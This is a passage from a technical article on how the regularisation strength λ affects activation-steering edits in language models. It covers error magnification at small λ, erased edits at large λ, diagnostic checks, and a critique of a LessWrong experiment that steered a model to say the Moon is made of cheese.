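Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the earlier activations, J the Jacobian and N the covariance matrix of the noise. Setting Σ = τ²I and N = ν²I gives ridge regression again. With a realistic Σ, the estimate moves more easily along directions in which activations naturally vary. The right covariances depend on the input and the layer, so Shu uses the formula only as an ideal and fits maps by ridge regression in practice.

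### The same behaviour in a classical problem

None of this is peculiar to neural networks. A standard test case is the Phillips equation, in which the task is to recover a function f from a blurred version g:

∫ K(s − x) f(x) dx = g(s), for s and x between −6 and 6

The blur K(u) is 1 + cos(πu/3) when |u| is less than 3 and zero otherwise, and the f to recover is a bump of the same shape. Fast ripples are the weak directions because blurring averages them out. For very fast ripples, doubling the frequency cuts the amplitude left in g to about an eighth, so exact deblurring has to amplify it about eight times as much, along with any noise at that frequency. *Some matrix nearness problems suggested by Tikhonov regularization* (2016) notes that in problems of this type, the singular functions typically oscillate more as the singular values shrink.

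Vasilaky and Vasilaky divided the equation into 400 unknowns and set the noise to 5% of the size of g. Without a penalty, the noise in the recovered function would be thousands of times larger than the function. The best ridge setting was λ = 0.156, which halves the component along any direction with a singular value of 0.39 and leaves an error of about 4%. They found this λ using the true solution, which isn't available in a real problem.

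The ridge filter's gradual rise from zero to one increases the error here. The filter 1 − exp(−σ²/κ) rises more steeply, and with its single parameter κ at its best value, its mean squared error was 32% lower than ridge's. The advantage depends on the signal. In a test on reconstructing images from scans, this filter reduced the relative error by roughly 30–40% for a smooth image, but by no more than 3% for one with sharp edges, whose signal extends further into the weak directions.

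In house-price data, weak directions carry real information. Vasilaky and Vasilaky studied 1,460 sales with 288 features, and first estimated the noise variance with a rule that counts everything beyond the leading 28 directions as noise. The rule gave 0.071, about seven times the 0.010 estimated from the regression's residuals, because it counted many small effects spread across features as noise. Since λ is proportional to the noise variance, the inflated estimate made the penalty too strong, and replacing that estimate lowered ridge's error on unseen sales by 9%. Paired activations could resemble either case, and the singular values alone are not enough to tell which, because they do not show which directions carry the signal.

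### The scale of λ

The effect of λ depends on its size relative to the squared singular values of A. If the output units change so that A and t are both ten times as large, the equation Aδ = t has the same solutions, but every σᵢ² is 100 times as large. λ must then also be 100 times as large to give the same ridge edit.

For a fitted map, the matrix of training activations takes the place of A. Its squared singular values grow with the size of the activations, which usually differs between layers, and roughly double when the number of examples doubles. The λ of 1,500 in the LessWrong experiment about the Moon therefore can't be reused for another model, or even for the same model with a different number of prompts.

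Conventions add to the confusion:

- Some papers penalise the mean squared error over N examples instead of the sum, which makes their λ smaller by a factor of N for the same solution. Timmermans and Alvarez point out such a difference between their formula and an earlier paper's.
- Others compare their setting with σ instead of σ². In *Regularization of Discrete Ill-Conditioned Problems Done Right* (2024), the parameter γ works this way, so γ = 0.1 corresponds to λ = 0.01.

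A relative λ removes the units. It is the fraction

ρ = λ / (mean of the σᵢ²)

and the mean is easy to compute without a decomposition, since it equals the sum of the squared entries of A divided by the number of columns (counting any singular values of zero). Shu sets λ by an equivalent rule with ρ = 0.01, for image networks as well as GPT-2 Small. Fixing ρ made the setting portable across layers with very different scales, but because the main experiments kept the same value throughout, they don't show that 0.01 is the best choice.

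When λ is set as a fraction ρ of the mean squared singular value, the filter factors still depend on how the squared singular values are spread around that mean. In the three-direction example, v₁ accounts for most of the mean of 33.7, so ρ = 0.01 gives λ = 0.34, which removes a quarter of the component that the edit needs along v₂. In the Phillips problem, nearly all of the 400 singular values are close to zero, so the best λ is about 60% of the mean squared singular value but only 0.5% of the largest.

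The threshold for truncation is usually already set as a fraction of the largest singular value, σ₁. To fit regressions on transformer activations, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) tried fractions such as 10⁻¹⁵, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻² and kept the one that predicted held-out data best. These are fractions of σ₁, while ridge's λ is on the scale of σ₁², so they must be squared to compare them with ridge. For example, a cut at 10⁻²σ₁ falls at the soft threshold of ridge with λ = 10⁻⁴σ₁². A fraction of 10⁻¹⁵ is close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, so it amounts to almost no regularisation.

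## Too little regularisation: how small errors produce incoherent text

When λ is far smaller than every squared singular value, all the filter factors are close to one, and the edit contains nearly everything the inverse produces, errors included. The usual account of how such an edit ruins a model's text makes five claims:

1. The readout map has weak directions, with singular values that are small but not zero.
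2. The wanted change t, or the map itself, contains some error.
3. Inverting the map divides that error by the small singular values.
4. The resulting edit takes the activation off-distribution.
5. The later layers then produce bad text.

The third claim follows from arithmetic alone, but the others depend on the map, the data and the model. If one of those other claims is false, a tiny λ may do no harm.

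### Where the errors come from

The claim about weak directions doesn't apply to the most common edits, differences in means and single-probe edits, because neither normally involves dividing by a small singular value. The problem arises only when the map has several rows and some very small singular values, as Jacobians estimated from real prompts often do.

Errors enter the target when a researcher takes it from another prompt. Hernandez and colleagues, for example, replaced Miles Davis's trumpet with Cat Stevens's guitar. The two final-layer states may have differed in more than the instrument, and the formula included every difference in the edit.

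An error in the map acts like an error in the target. Suppose the true map is A, the estimate is A + E, and the correct edit is δ*, so that t = Aδ*. Inverting the estimate gives

(A + E)⁻¹t = δ* − (A + E)⁻¹Eδ*

The last term is the estimated inverse applied to Eδ*, so it has the same effect as an error of that size in t. If Eδ* has a component of 0.1 along an output direction where the estimate's singular value is 0.01, the edit is wrong by 10, even if t is perfect. An error in the estimate's overall scale is milder because it changes the edit by the same factor in weak and strong directions. If the estimate is too small by a factor of 2.25, the whole edit is 2.25 times too long.

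Small errors can also add up. The squares of perpendicular errors add, so an error of 0.1 in each of 3,840 weak directions gives a total error of 0.1 × √3,840, or about 6.2. If the activation has length 5, the error is longer than the activation.

### The rank sweep on relation maps

The clearest experimental sign of this magnification comes from the 2023 work on relations, which Hernandez's group presented at the ICLR conference in 2024. The group collected 47 relations covering more than 10,000 facts: 26 factual relations (a country and its capital), 8 commonsense ones (a fruit and its colour), 6 linguistic ones (a verb and its past tense) and 7 that reflect biases (an occupation and a gender). They kept only the facts the model already completed correctly. Most of the experiments used GPT-J, a model with 4,096 numbers per activation.

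For each relation, W is the averaged Jacobian that maps the activation s at the subject's last token to the final-layer state o. When computing the Jacobian for each of the eight examples, the researchers put the other seven in the prompt as demonstrations. To change the answer, they replaced s with

s + W†(o′ − o)

where o′ is the final-layer state for a subject with the new answer and W† is a truncated pseudoinverse. An edit succeeded if the first token of the new answer became the model's top prediction.

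For each relation, a grid search chose the layer and the rank of W† that gave the most successful edits. The average success rate across relations, 81%, therefore describes the method at its best.

Edit success rose with rank up to about 256, a sixteenth of the available directions, and then fell. At lower ranks, the inverse omits directions that the edit needs. At higher ranks, according to the paper, noisy small singular values overwhelm the contribution of the meaningful ones.

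Over the same sweep, the map's faithfulness (the fraction of subjects for which it predicts the same next token as the full model) stayed level beyond rank 256. Division by small singular values would explain why the inverse went wrong while the predictions held steady, since weak directions hardly affect a prediction but can dominate an inverse. Testing the map's predictions therefore doesn't reveal a faulty inverse.

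The group also tried replacing the whole activation for Miles Davis with the one for Cat Stevens. This is often a large edit, but the model produces the new activation on ordinary text. For the relations they plotted, the W† edits succeeded and failed at much the same layers as the full replacement. Both did worse in deep layers, and the researchers suggest that by then attention has already carried information about the original subject to later positions. Regularisation may therefore not be the reason an edit fails there, and comparing the edit with a full replacement is a way to check.

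The paper includes four before-and-after text examples and a judgement that the edits preserve fluency. One edited continuation of "Siri was created by" credits Google and goes on to mention Google Maps. All four examples show edits that worked, so they give no information about text quality at excessive ranks. The sweep shows that too little regularisation loses the intended effect, but it doesn't show that the text becomes incoherent.

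Scoring only the first token is another weakness. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo-3-7B where each of 91 people had studied, and it began its answer with "University" for 54 of them. For such a relation, a correct first token is weak evidence that the rest of the answer is right.

### What later studies found in the maps

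Later research supports the idea that a relation map needs only a few of its directions. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues trained a single compact model to generate the maps for all 47 relations (*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, NeurIPS 2025). Versions with fewer than a million parameters predicted answers better than 47 separate averaged Jacobians, which together hold about 788 million numbers and had a mean accuracy of 0.41. Given the sizes the group tried, a model that small can only generate maps of rank about 100 or less.

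The 100 directions may not capture everything about a relation, because the comparison used facts from the training data. On unseen facts from a larger set of 79 relations, the compact models scored 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always guessing the most common answer.

Christ's group also applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Some maps transferred with accuracies above 0.7, and maps tended to transfer between relations that shared a property, such as gender. The group concludes that the maps extract broad properties, such as the country associated with something, rather than individual relations. If that is right, an edit that uses a map's inverse may change a property that the model uses in many other contexts, even if the inverse is perfectly stable.

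Other work suggests that averaged Jacobians contain considerable error. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) studied whether a sentence's activation linearly encodes its language, tense, subjectivity and truthfulness. They trained a linear probe to reproduce the model's probabilities for the possible answers. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the probe agreed closely with the models on tense and truthfulness. The averaged Jacobian came close to the probe only on truthfulness, and its results depended heavily on the scale factor applied to it. The probe found a linear map for tense that the Jacobian missed, so at least part of the Jacobian's failure must come from error in the estimate. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the probe learned from thousands of sentences and the two methods used different prompts.

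*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It used more data and an objective that rewards the right direction regardless of length, and found linear encodings that the averaged Jacobian had missed.

Better estimation will not make linear maps work for every relation, however. Rohweder and colleagues found that the map for capital cities agreed with OLMo-3-7B for 87.5% of subjects, while the map for people's fathers agreed for only 7.5%. They also used the prompt "{} is known for", which doesn't mention the relation, to calculate how prominent each answer already was in the subject's activation. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the success of the maps. If an activation barely encodes a person's father in linear form, no value of λ will make a linear map a good guide for changing the answer.

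All these results concern prediction. Valer's group left steering to future work, and *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025), which applied the maps to word forms, did not investigate whether they also work for causal edits.

### Why a step along a weak direction can do harm

In the three-direction example, the spurious step of 10 along v₃ changes the predicted output by only 0.1. One could object that even a long step along a weak direction should not matter, because moving along a weak direction barely changes the output.

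One explanation for the incoherent text is that the readout map describes only one later quantity, while the model uses the activation for many others. A direction that barely affects a set of honesty probes may be essential for grammar. This explanation is weaker when the map covers the entire final-layer state at the same token position, because the map then captures nearly everything that affects the next token. Even then, attention can carry the disturbance to other positions.

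The closest measurement comes from Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*. They steered activations to a fixed cosine with a concept direction, then rotated the part of each activation perpendicular to that direction. The rotation changed neither the length nor the cosine, so a probe along the concept direction would not have detected it. They then measured perplexity, which rises as a model gives less probability to the actual next tokens of a text.

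Rotating activations by 0.1 radians raised perplexity by 5–6%. Rotating them by 0.2 radians, which moves an activation by at most a fifth of its length, raised it by 22–23%. At 0.2 radians, rotating towards directions in which activations naturally vary a lot raised perplexity by 32–43%, compared with 15–21% for random directions, though the experiment included only two directions of each kind. The results show that a sideways step can damage predictions without affecting the targeted score. The experiment did not test the weak directions of an inverted map, and it started from activations that were already steered.

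Another possible explanation is that the map may be accurate only near the original activation. For example, a unit in a later layer might output zero until the activation has moved more than 3 along v₃, and then output the excess. Its slope is zero at the starting point, so it contributes nothing to the Jacobian, but after a step of 10 it outputs 7. v₃ is weak in the readout map because small steps along it have little effect, but a step twice as long as the activation is not small.

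#### How normalisation shrinks the useful edit

A long spurious component changes the input to later blocks even if no later computation uses v₃. Layer normalisation makes a block's input depend on each component's share of the total length, and the spurious component reduces the share of everything else.

Say the activation has length 5, the useful edit has length 1.41, and the spurious edit has length 10, all perpendicular to one another. (Assume also that the entries of each vector average zero, so that subtracting the mean changes nothing.) With the useful edit alone, the new length is

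√(25 + 2) = 5.20

and the useful share is 1.41/5.20 = 0.27. With the spurious edit as well, the length is

√(25 + 2 + 100) = 11.27

and the useful share drops to 1.41/11.27, or about 0.125. The edit that the researcher wanted is still there in full, but its contribution to the next block's input is less than half as large.

Aparin and Gaintseva's probe experiments support the idea that relative sizes matter more than absolute sizes. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a sentiment probe was 92.5% accurate on raw activations and 92.4% accurate on activations scaled to length 1. A probe given only the lengths was 53.4% accurate, close to chance.

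The table applies the same calculation to the ridge edits from the three-direction example.

| λ | Length of edit | Length of edited activation | Useful share | Original activation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.10 | 11.27 | 0.125 | 0.44 |
| 0.0001 | 5.20 | 7.21 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 1.41 | 5.20 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 5.02 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The useful share is nearly as low at λ = 0 as at λ = 100. With too little regularisation, an edit can therefore seem to have no effect, a symptom people usually associate with too much. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by the length of the edit, which is about twice the activation's length at λ = 0 and a tenth of it at λ = 100. Raising the steering strength to correct the weak effect at λ = 0 would make the edited activation even more spurious.

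The spurious component shrinks the useful edit and the original activation by the same factor, so a smaller share would not change how a purely linear block with no constant terms ranks the possible answers. A smaller share weakens the edit's effect through the parts of a block that respond to absolute size, such as units that activate only above a threshold. For example, a share of 0.27 might be enough to activate a unit when 0.125 is not.

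This could explain the fall in edit success beyond rank 256. In those experiments the edit is at the subject's position and the answer comes later in the text, so attention has to carry the information forward, and it reads the normalised activation. A long spurious component would therefore reduce the information attention carries about both guitars and trumpets. Hernandez's group did not measure the lengths of the edits at different ranks, so this is a conjecture.

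Normalisation can also directly make the text less coherent if the edit is at the position that predicts the next token. If the spurious component survives to the last layer and has no direct effect on any token's score, the final normalisation multiplies all the differences between token scores by 5.20/11.27, or 0.46. If a sensible next word leads a nonsensical one by 5 points, the odds in its favour then fall from about 148 to 1 to about 10 to 1. Raising the sampling temperature (which controls randomness) from 1 to 2.2 would have the same effect. Over a few hundred tokens, many such changes in the odds would make the text visibly worse.

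### What displaced activations do to text

Aparin and Gaintseva's main experiment indicates how quickly the damage grows with the size of a displacement. They steered seven models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, along difference-in-means directions for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. At a layer three-quarters of the way through each model, they rotated every token's activation until its cosine similarity with the direction reached a target value, then measured perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages.

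The table gives perplexity as a multiple of its value without steering. The second column, calculated from the geometry, shows how long an added vector would have to be, relative to an activation that starts perpendicular to the concept direction, to turn that activation by the same angle.

| Target cosine | Equivalent added vector | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 1.2 times the length | Change in task score, original length (percentage points) |
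|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 |

A vector a tenth as long as the activation did almost no harm, but one about as long as the activation destroyed the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The intended effect also weakened at the highest setting. As the cosine rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the activations became more aligned with the concept, but the gain in the task score halved.

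The harm in these experiments came mainly from the change in the activation's direction, not its length. Restoring the original length after adding an ordinary steering vector made little difference, and in the worked example it would leave the useful share at 0.125. In the column for longer activations, making the steered activation 20% longer without changing its direction almost halved the perplexity at the highest setting. Normalisation removes a uniform change of length from each block's input, so the extra length can matter only by changing the relative size of what later layers add. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for other information.

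By these standards, the spurious edit in the example is extreme. It is twice as long as the activation, which is beyond anything in the table, and it makes the activation 125% longer. In the instruction-tuned models that Aparin and Gaintseva measured, the standard deviation of activation lengths during generation was 11–21% of the mean. The perplexity figures do not apply directly to this edit, because the model demonstrably uses concept directions, whereas v₃ has only a weak effect, at least on the readout map's output.

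Two other studies show that the path of an edit matters as well as its size. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) used questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and compared moving activations between concepts in a straight line with moving them along a curved surface fitted to natural activations. The straight path led to outputs unlike those of the unedited model, while the curved path produced smooth transitions between neighbouring concepts. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotated activations within two planes that both contained the feature direction. Perplexity stayed low and stable at every angle in one plane, but was higher and more erratic in the other, where the model sometimes produced gibberish.

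*Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes this pattern in its mathematical model, where a quantity called validity decreases as steering moves an activation away from natural ones. Because the model assumes the decline, it is not further evidence for it.

Studies that vary the steering strength α agree that text deteriorates at high settings:

- In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the steering effect levelled off as α grew, while perplexity and repetition worsened sharply. Measures to preserve fluency reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third.
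- *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tracked how far steering moved the activations of Qwen3.6-27B. With uniform steering, cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, rose at higher strengths, in step with a decline in the coherence scores that a judge gave the text.

Steering can make text much less coherent even at a single strength. Across the behaviours in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered text had an average coherence score of 49.3, compared with about 88 when the researchers prompted the model for the same behaviours.

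These comparisons vary α, an angle or a path, but not λ. They show that a large or badly directed displacement damages text, whatever its cause. The experiments that do vary regularisation mostly don't measure this damage. Hernandez's group varied the rank and counted successful edits, and Tan, Le and Williams-King compared full and truncated inverses by their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The claim that a small λ leads to incoherent text therefore combines evidence that an inverse with too many directions makes poor edits with separate evidence that some poor edits ruin text. A direct test would hold the target and α fixed, lower λ, and record both edit length and perplexity.

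*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, the study that got its best results with no regularisation, varied both α and λ. It also aimed for edits about 15% as long as the activation, after finding that edits of about 4% were too weak to stand out from noise. Limiting the length this way would stop a magnified error from making the edit long, although the edit could still point in the wrong direction. The matrix may also have had no very small singular values, in which case there would have been little magnified error.

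## Too much regularisation: when the edit vanishes and when it does not

A very large λ shrinks whatever it penalises to zero. If it penalises the edit itself, the model runs as if unedited. If it penalises the matrix that computes the new activation, that matrix becomes zero, and the rest of the model no longer receives any information from the old activation.

### What remains at a very large λ

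With the penalty on δ, the ridge solution is (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀt. All the singular values of AᵀA + λI are at least λ, so

‖δ‖ ≤ ‖Aᵀt‖/λ

and the edit shrinks towards zero as λ grows. The same happens to a matrix D in the edit h′ = h + Dh. Fitting D to pairs of activations, so that xᵢ + Dxᵢ lands near yᵢ, gives

D = [Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)xᵢᵀ] [Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ + λI]⁻¹

which also tends to zero, leaving h′ = h.

A map h′ = Mh + b with the penalty on M behaves differently because of the constant b. Researchers usually leave the constant out of the penalty, as *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) notes for ridge regression in general. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = ȳ − Mx̄, where x̄ and ȳ are the average source and target activations. The map is then

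h′ = ȳ + M(h − x̄)

with M = S_yx(S_xx + λI)⁻¹. Here S_xx is the sum of (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ over the examples, and S_yx is the sum of (yᵢ − ȳ)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ. As λ grows, M tends to zero and h′ tends to ȳ, whatever h was.

If the map acts at every token position, all positions then hold the same vector. Attention takes weighted averages over positions, and an average of identical vectors is the same vector whatever the weights. The later layers of a standard transformer would therefore produce the same next-token probabilities for every prompt and at every step, so a model that always picks the most likely token would keep repeating one token.

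If the map has no constant, or the penalty covers the constant too, every activation becomes zero. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) use this map in *Representation Surgery* as an example of an edit that hides a concept from any classifier but has little practical use, because it discards everything else.

The remaining option is to penalise the distance from the identity, λ‖M − I‖². Writing M = I + D turns the problem into predicting the change yᵢ − xᵢ from xᵢ, with a penalty on D and a free constant. D tends to zero, the constant tends to ȳ − x̄, and the limit is

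h′ = h + (ȳ − x̄)

This is ordinary steering with a difference in means. It is a special case of a ridge estimator that shrinks coefficients towards any chosen target instead of zero, described in *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets* (2020).

Singh and colleagues arrive at the same shift without a penalty. They look for the affine map that moves one class's mean onto another's with the least squared change to the activations, and the solution is a translation. According to *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026), difference-in-means methods implicitly assume that both classes have the same covariance. When the covariances differ a lot, a full affine map can match the target class better, but a heavy penalty towards the identity removes that advantage.

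A one-dimensional example shows all these limits. Suppose an activation takes the values 4, 5 and 6 on three source prompts (average 5), and 7, 9 and 11 on the matching target prompts (average 9). The table shows where each method maps new activations of 4 and 6.

| What the penalty shrinks | λ = 0 | λ = 2 | λ = 200 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ in h + δ | 8 and 10 | 6.4 and 8.4 | 4.06 and 6.06 | 4 and 6 |
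| D in h + Dh | 7.22 and 10.83 | 7.14 and 10.71 | 4.90 and 7.34 | 4 and 6 |
| M in Mh + b | 7 and 11 | 8 and 10 | 8.98 and 9.02 | 9 and 9 |
| M − 1 in Mh + b | 7 and 11 | 7.5 and 10.5 | 7.99 and 10.01 | 8 and 10 |

Penalising M gives M = 4/(2 + λ). At λ = 2, M is 1, so the map happens to be the difference-in-means shift. At λ = 200, the map brings two activations that started 2 apart to within 0.04 of each other.

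D fades more slowly than the others. Its formula is 62/(77 + λ), where 77 is the sum of the squared source activations. For the maps with a free constant, the corresponding sum uses squared deviations from the average and is only 2.

### Filters that erase the activation

Conceptors show that the way a researcher applies a matrix can matter as much as the penalty. A conceptor is a filter that reproduces the activations associated with a concept, fitted with a penalty on the filter's own size. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, give the solution as

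C = R(R + λI)⁻¹

where R is the covariance matrix of the activations around a reference point c. Along a direction with variance r, the filter keeps the fraction r/(r + λ). The edited activation is c + C(h − c), so a very large λ sends every activation to c.

An earlier paper by the same group applied conceptors without a reference point. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, compared two rules:

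- replacement, h′ = αCh, which tends to zero as λ grows
- interpolation, h′ = (1 − α)h + αCh, which tends to (1 − α)h

When α is below 1, the interpolation limit is just a scaled-down copy of the original activation, so after layer normalisation the next block receives almost its usual input. The same filter at the same λ therefore does very little under interpolation, but erases the prompt under the other rule.

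Researchers remove a concept with the complement, I − C, which has a different limit as λ grows. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) notes that the complement keeps the fraction that C removes, and that a separate gain then multiplies the result. When λ is very large, C removes everything, so the complement keeps everything and only the gain changes the activations.

In the group's experiments, replacement produced degenerate text in 38% of configurations, and interpolation did in 13%. The researchers counted a configuration as degenerate if its outputs averaged more than twice the length of the unedited model's, which catches text that repeats until the length limit. These percentages pool many settings, so they do not isolate the effect of λ.

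Replacement can also erase most of an activation at a tiny λ. The group fitted each conceptor to 200 sentences, so R has at most 200 nonzero variances, while an activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries. At λ = 0.01, the filter factors for sentiment added up to 196.4 on average across that model's layers, so the filter kept nearly everything within the 200 directions and nothing in the other 2,100 or so. Degenerate text is therefore not a reliable sign that λ is too high.

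### Partial loss

Before an edit vanishes, its parts shrink at different rates. Suppose a readout map has a singular value of 4 for general negativity and 0.5 for the particular kind of negativity (disappointment rather than anger, say), and an edit is meant to change both.

| λ | Share of the change in negativity | Share of the change in kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 96% |
| 1 | 94% | 20% |
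| 16 | 50% | 1.5% |

At λ = 1, the text might turn negative without sounding especially disappointed. Multiplying the edit by five would restore the disappointment but make the text nearly five times as negative as intended.

This account of partial loss is derived from the filter factors, not from experiments. It also assumes that the strong directions carry the crude version of the concept. For a filter or a fitted map, a direction is strong because activations vary a lot along it, and that variation may have little to do with the concept.

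Triantafyllopoulos and Cho's work on geometry gives a way to check the assumption. They divided their examples into groups, such as reviews from three domains for sentiment and fourteen kinds of symptom for depression. They left out one group, found the 20 directions in which the other groups' activations varied most, and measured how much of the left-out group's difference in means lay within those directions.

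| Model | Sentiment | Political stance | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 96% | 74% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 58% | 82% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 43% | 30% | 30% |

The percentages are shares of squared length. In Qwen, a λ that preserved only these 20 directions would keep nearly all of the contrast for sentiment. In OLMo, it would lose most of the contrast for every concept, so the edit might not keep even a crude version of it. The measurements are of activations, not generated text. They also treat each direction as either kept or dropped, whereas ridge weakens directions gradually.

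Losing weak directions can also help. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted linear probes to the directions with the largest downstream effects, and the restricted probes steered text substantially better. Their median accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Some of the detail that helps a probe detect concepts therefore has little influence on what the model writes.

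### Telling a vanished edit from an unused concept

When an edit leaves the text unchanged, λ may have removed the edit, or the edit may be intact but the model may not use the concept. Researchers have found many cases where information is easy to read from activations but hard to use for steering. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that, for errors in medical question answering, a probe's confidence on a question was essentially uncorrelated with the effect of steering on that question (r = −0.002). *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes concepts that are present in the activations but not aligned with the output, so steering with a difference in means has no effect. A difference in means has no λ, so regularisation cannot explain that failure.

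The simplest check is the length of the edit as a fraction of the activation's length. If it is 0.1%, the null result is very weak evidence about the concept. For a map with the penalty on M, length alone can be misleading, because the edit is large when the map is erasing its input. A better check in that case is how much the edited activations still differ between tokens. If they varied widely before the edit and are now nearly identical, λ is too high.

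#### Checking the readout

A researcher can also check whether the edit changed the readout it was supposed to change. The probe used to make the edit is unreliable for this check, because the edit may exploit that probe's errors. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) therefore trained separate validation probes on different data. They tested these probes on BERT, an older language model, with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the model must predict either "locks" or "lock".

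The completeness of an edit is one minus the distance between the validation probe's probabilities and the intended ones. Suppose an edit should change the subject from singular to plural. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.08 after the edit, completeness is 0.08, and it is not surprising if the verb stays the same. If the probability is 0.97 and the verb still doesn't change, it is more plausible that the model does not use the property in this form.

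The researchers also measured selectivity, which is high when an edit leaves other properties alone. Making no edit gives perfect selectivity but low completeness, so selectivity cannot be used to detect when λ has removed an edit. Across the methods they compared, edits that scored well on both measures together had larger effects on the model's behaviour. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

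A readout can miss an effective edit, though. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested vectors that make a model perform a task, across 12 tasks and 6 models. Some vectors worked even though the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to an intermediate activation, did not reveal the answer. A small nonlinear probe recovered the information in five of ten such cases, and none of the decoders tested recovered it in the other five. An unchanged readout is therefore weaker evidence that an edit has vanished than a tiny edit length is.

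#### Using a positive control

A positive control is an edit that is known to work, applied in the same experiment. If it fails too, the problem may be the layer, the token positions or the behavioural test. For example, *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that a vector for autonomy had no detectable effect when researchers added it only while the model was generating its answer. When they added it to the prompt as well, at the same strength, the model's tendency to ask instead of act fell by 0.76 standard deviations. The first result alone could have led them to conclude wrongly that the vector was useless.

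With more trials, a null result can rule out smaller effects. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a steered model never told a rival the truth in 1,000 trials, so the true rate is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence. If there had been 20 trials, the upper limit would have been 14%. The researchers also tested the opposite sign of the edit, because pushing some examples up and others down can leave the average unchanged. This test ruled out such a cancellation for only some of the trials.

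The checks are most useful in combination:

| Edited activations | Validation probe | Positive control | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as before | Unchanged | Works | λ has removed the edit |
| Clearly changed | Unchanged | Works | The edit misses the concept, or the probe misses the edit |
| Clearly changed | Reaches its target | Works | The model does not use the concept as encoded here |
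| Clearly changed | Reaches its target | Fails | The layer, the positions or the test is unsuitable |
| Nearly identical for all tokens | Same for all tokens | Works | A penalty on M has erased the input |

### The Moon made of cheese

The LessWrong post on matrix steering used ridge regression on centred data to fit the map from rock statements to cheese statements. At low λ, the edited Gemma3-1B generated contradictory text that described the Moon as rock and then corrected this to cheese. With λ above 1,500, it generated an answer that the Moon was made of cheese, with an invented history of the theory.

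The post gives the edit as h′ = Mh + b, with no coefficient for steering strength and no term that keeps part of the original activation. If the penalty had driven M to zero, the model could not have responded to the question. Its response had numbered headings and discussed Greek astronomy, so either M was far from zero or the edit left part of the activation unchanged.

In centred ridge regression, the effect of λ depends on its size relative to the number of examples multiplied by the variance along each direction. With 100 examples, a λ of 1,500 halves the component along a direction with a standard deviation of 3.9, but removes less than 0.2% of the component along a direction with a standard deviation of 100.

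*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds a few extremely large entries in every token's activation in Gemma 3, and these are larger in bigger models. They matter here only if they differ between examples, because centring removes anything constant. If they do, a penalty of 1,500 could be weak on a few directions and strong on most others. Triantafyllopoulos and Cho's group avoids this uncertainty in one experiment by setting λ equal to the average variance per direction.

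The constant b could simply explain the success. Along the directions that the penalty suppresses, the map gives every token the average value from the cheese statements. This removes the quirks of individual sentence pairs and keeps whatever the cheese statements have in common. The author's explanation is that a high λ keeps only the main semantic component. But ridge keeps the directions in which the source activations vary most and which help predict the target, and these need not correspond to the meaning of the statements.

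The edit also seems to have been sparse. According to the author, it changed 6,636 "neurons" across the whole model, usually between 20 and 300 per layer. If these are entries of the activation, they make up about 22% of the 29,952 entries in Gemma3-1B's 26 layers. The other 78% could still pass information about the question to later layers, even if M were close to zero. Mixing the edited activation with the original would have a similar effect.

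The evidence for a good range above 1,500 is thin because it comes from one author's account of a few selected examples from one small model. The published sample is less coherent than its description suggests. It includes the phrase "a layered, layered explanation", uses "layered" twice more in a single sentence about the Moon, and links the cheese element to "Lunar" cheese. When asked about perplexity, the author replied that it seemed low but gave no figure. The author also found that correcting grammar mistakes in the training sentences made the steering slightly worse, which suggests that the result depends on details of the dataset.

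Raising λ from 1,500 to 1.5 billion would be an informative test. If the map replaces every entry of the activation, the model should output one repeated token. If the map changes only about a fifth of the entries, the model might still generate an answer to the question that states that the Moon is cheese.

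## Regularisation strength and steering strength are different settings

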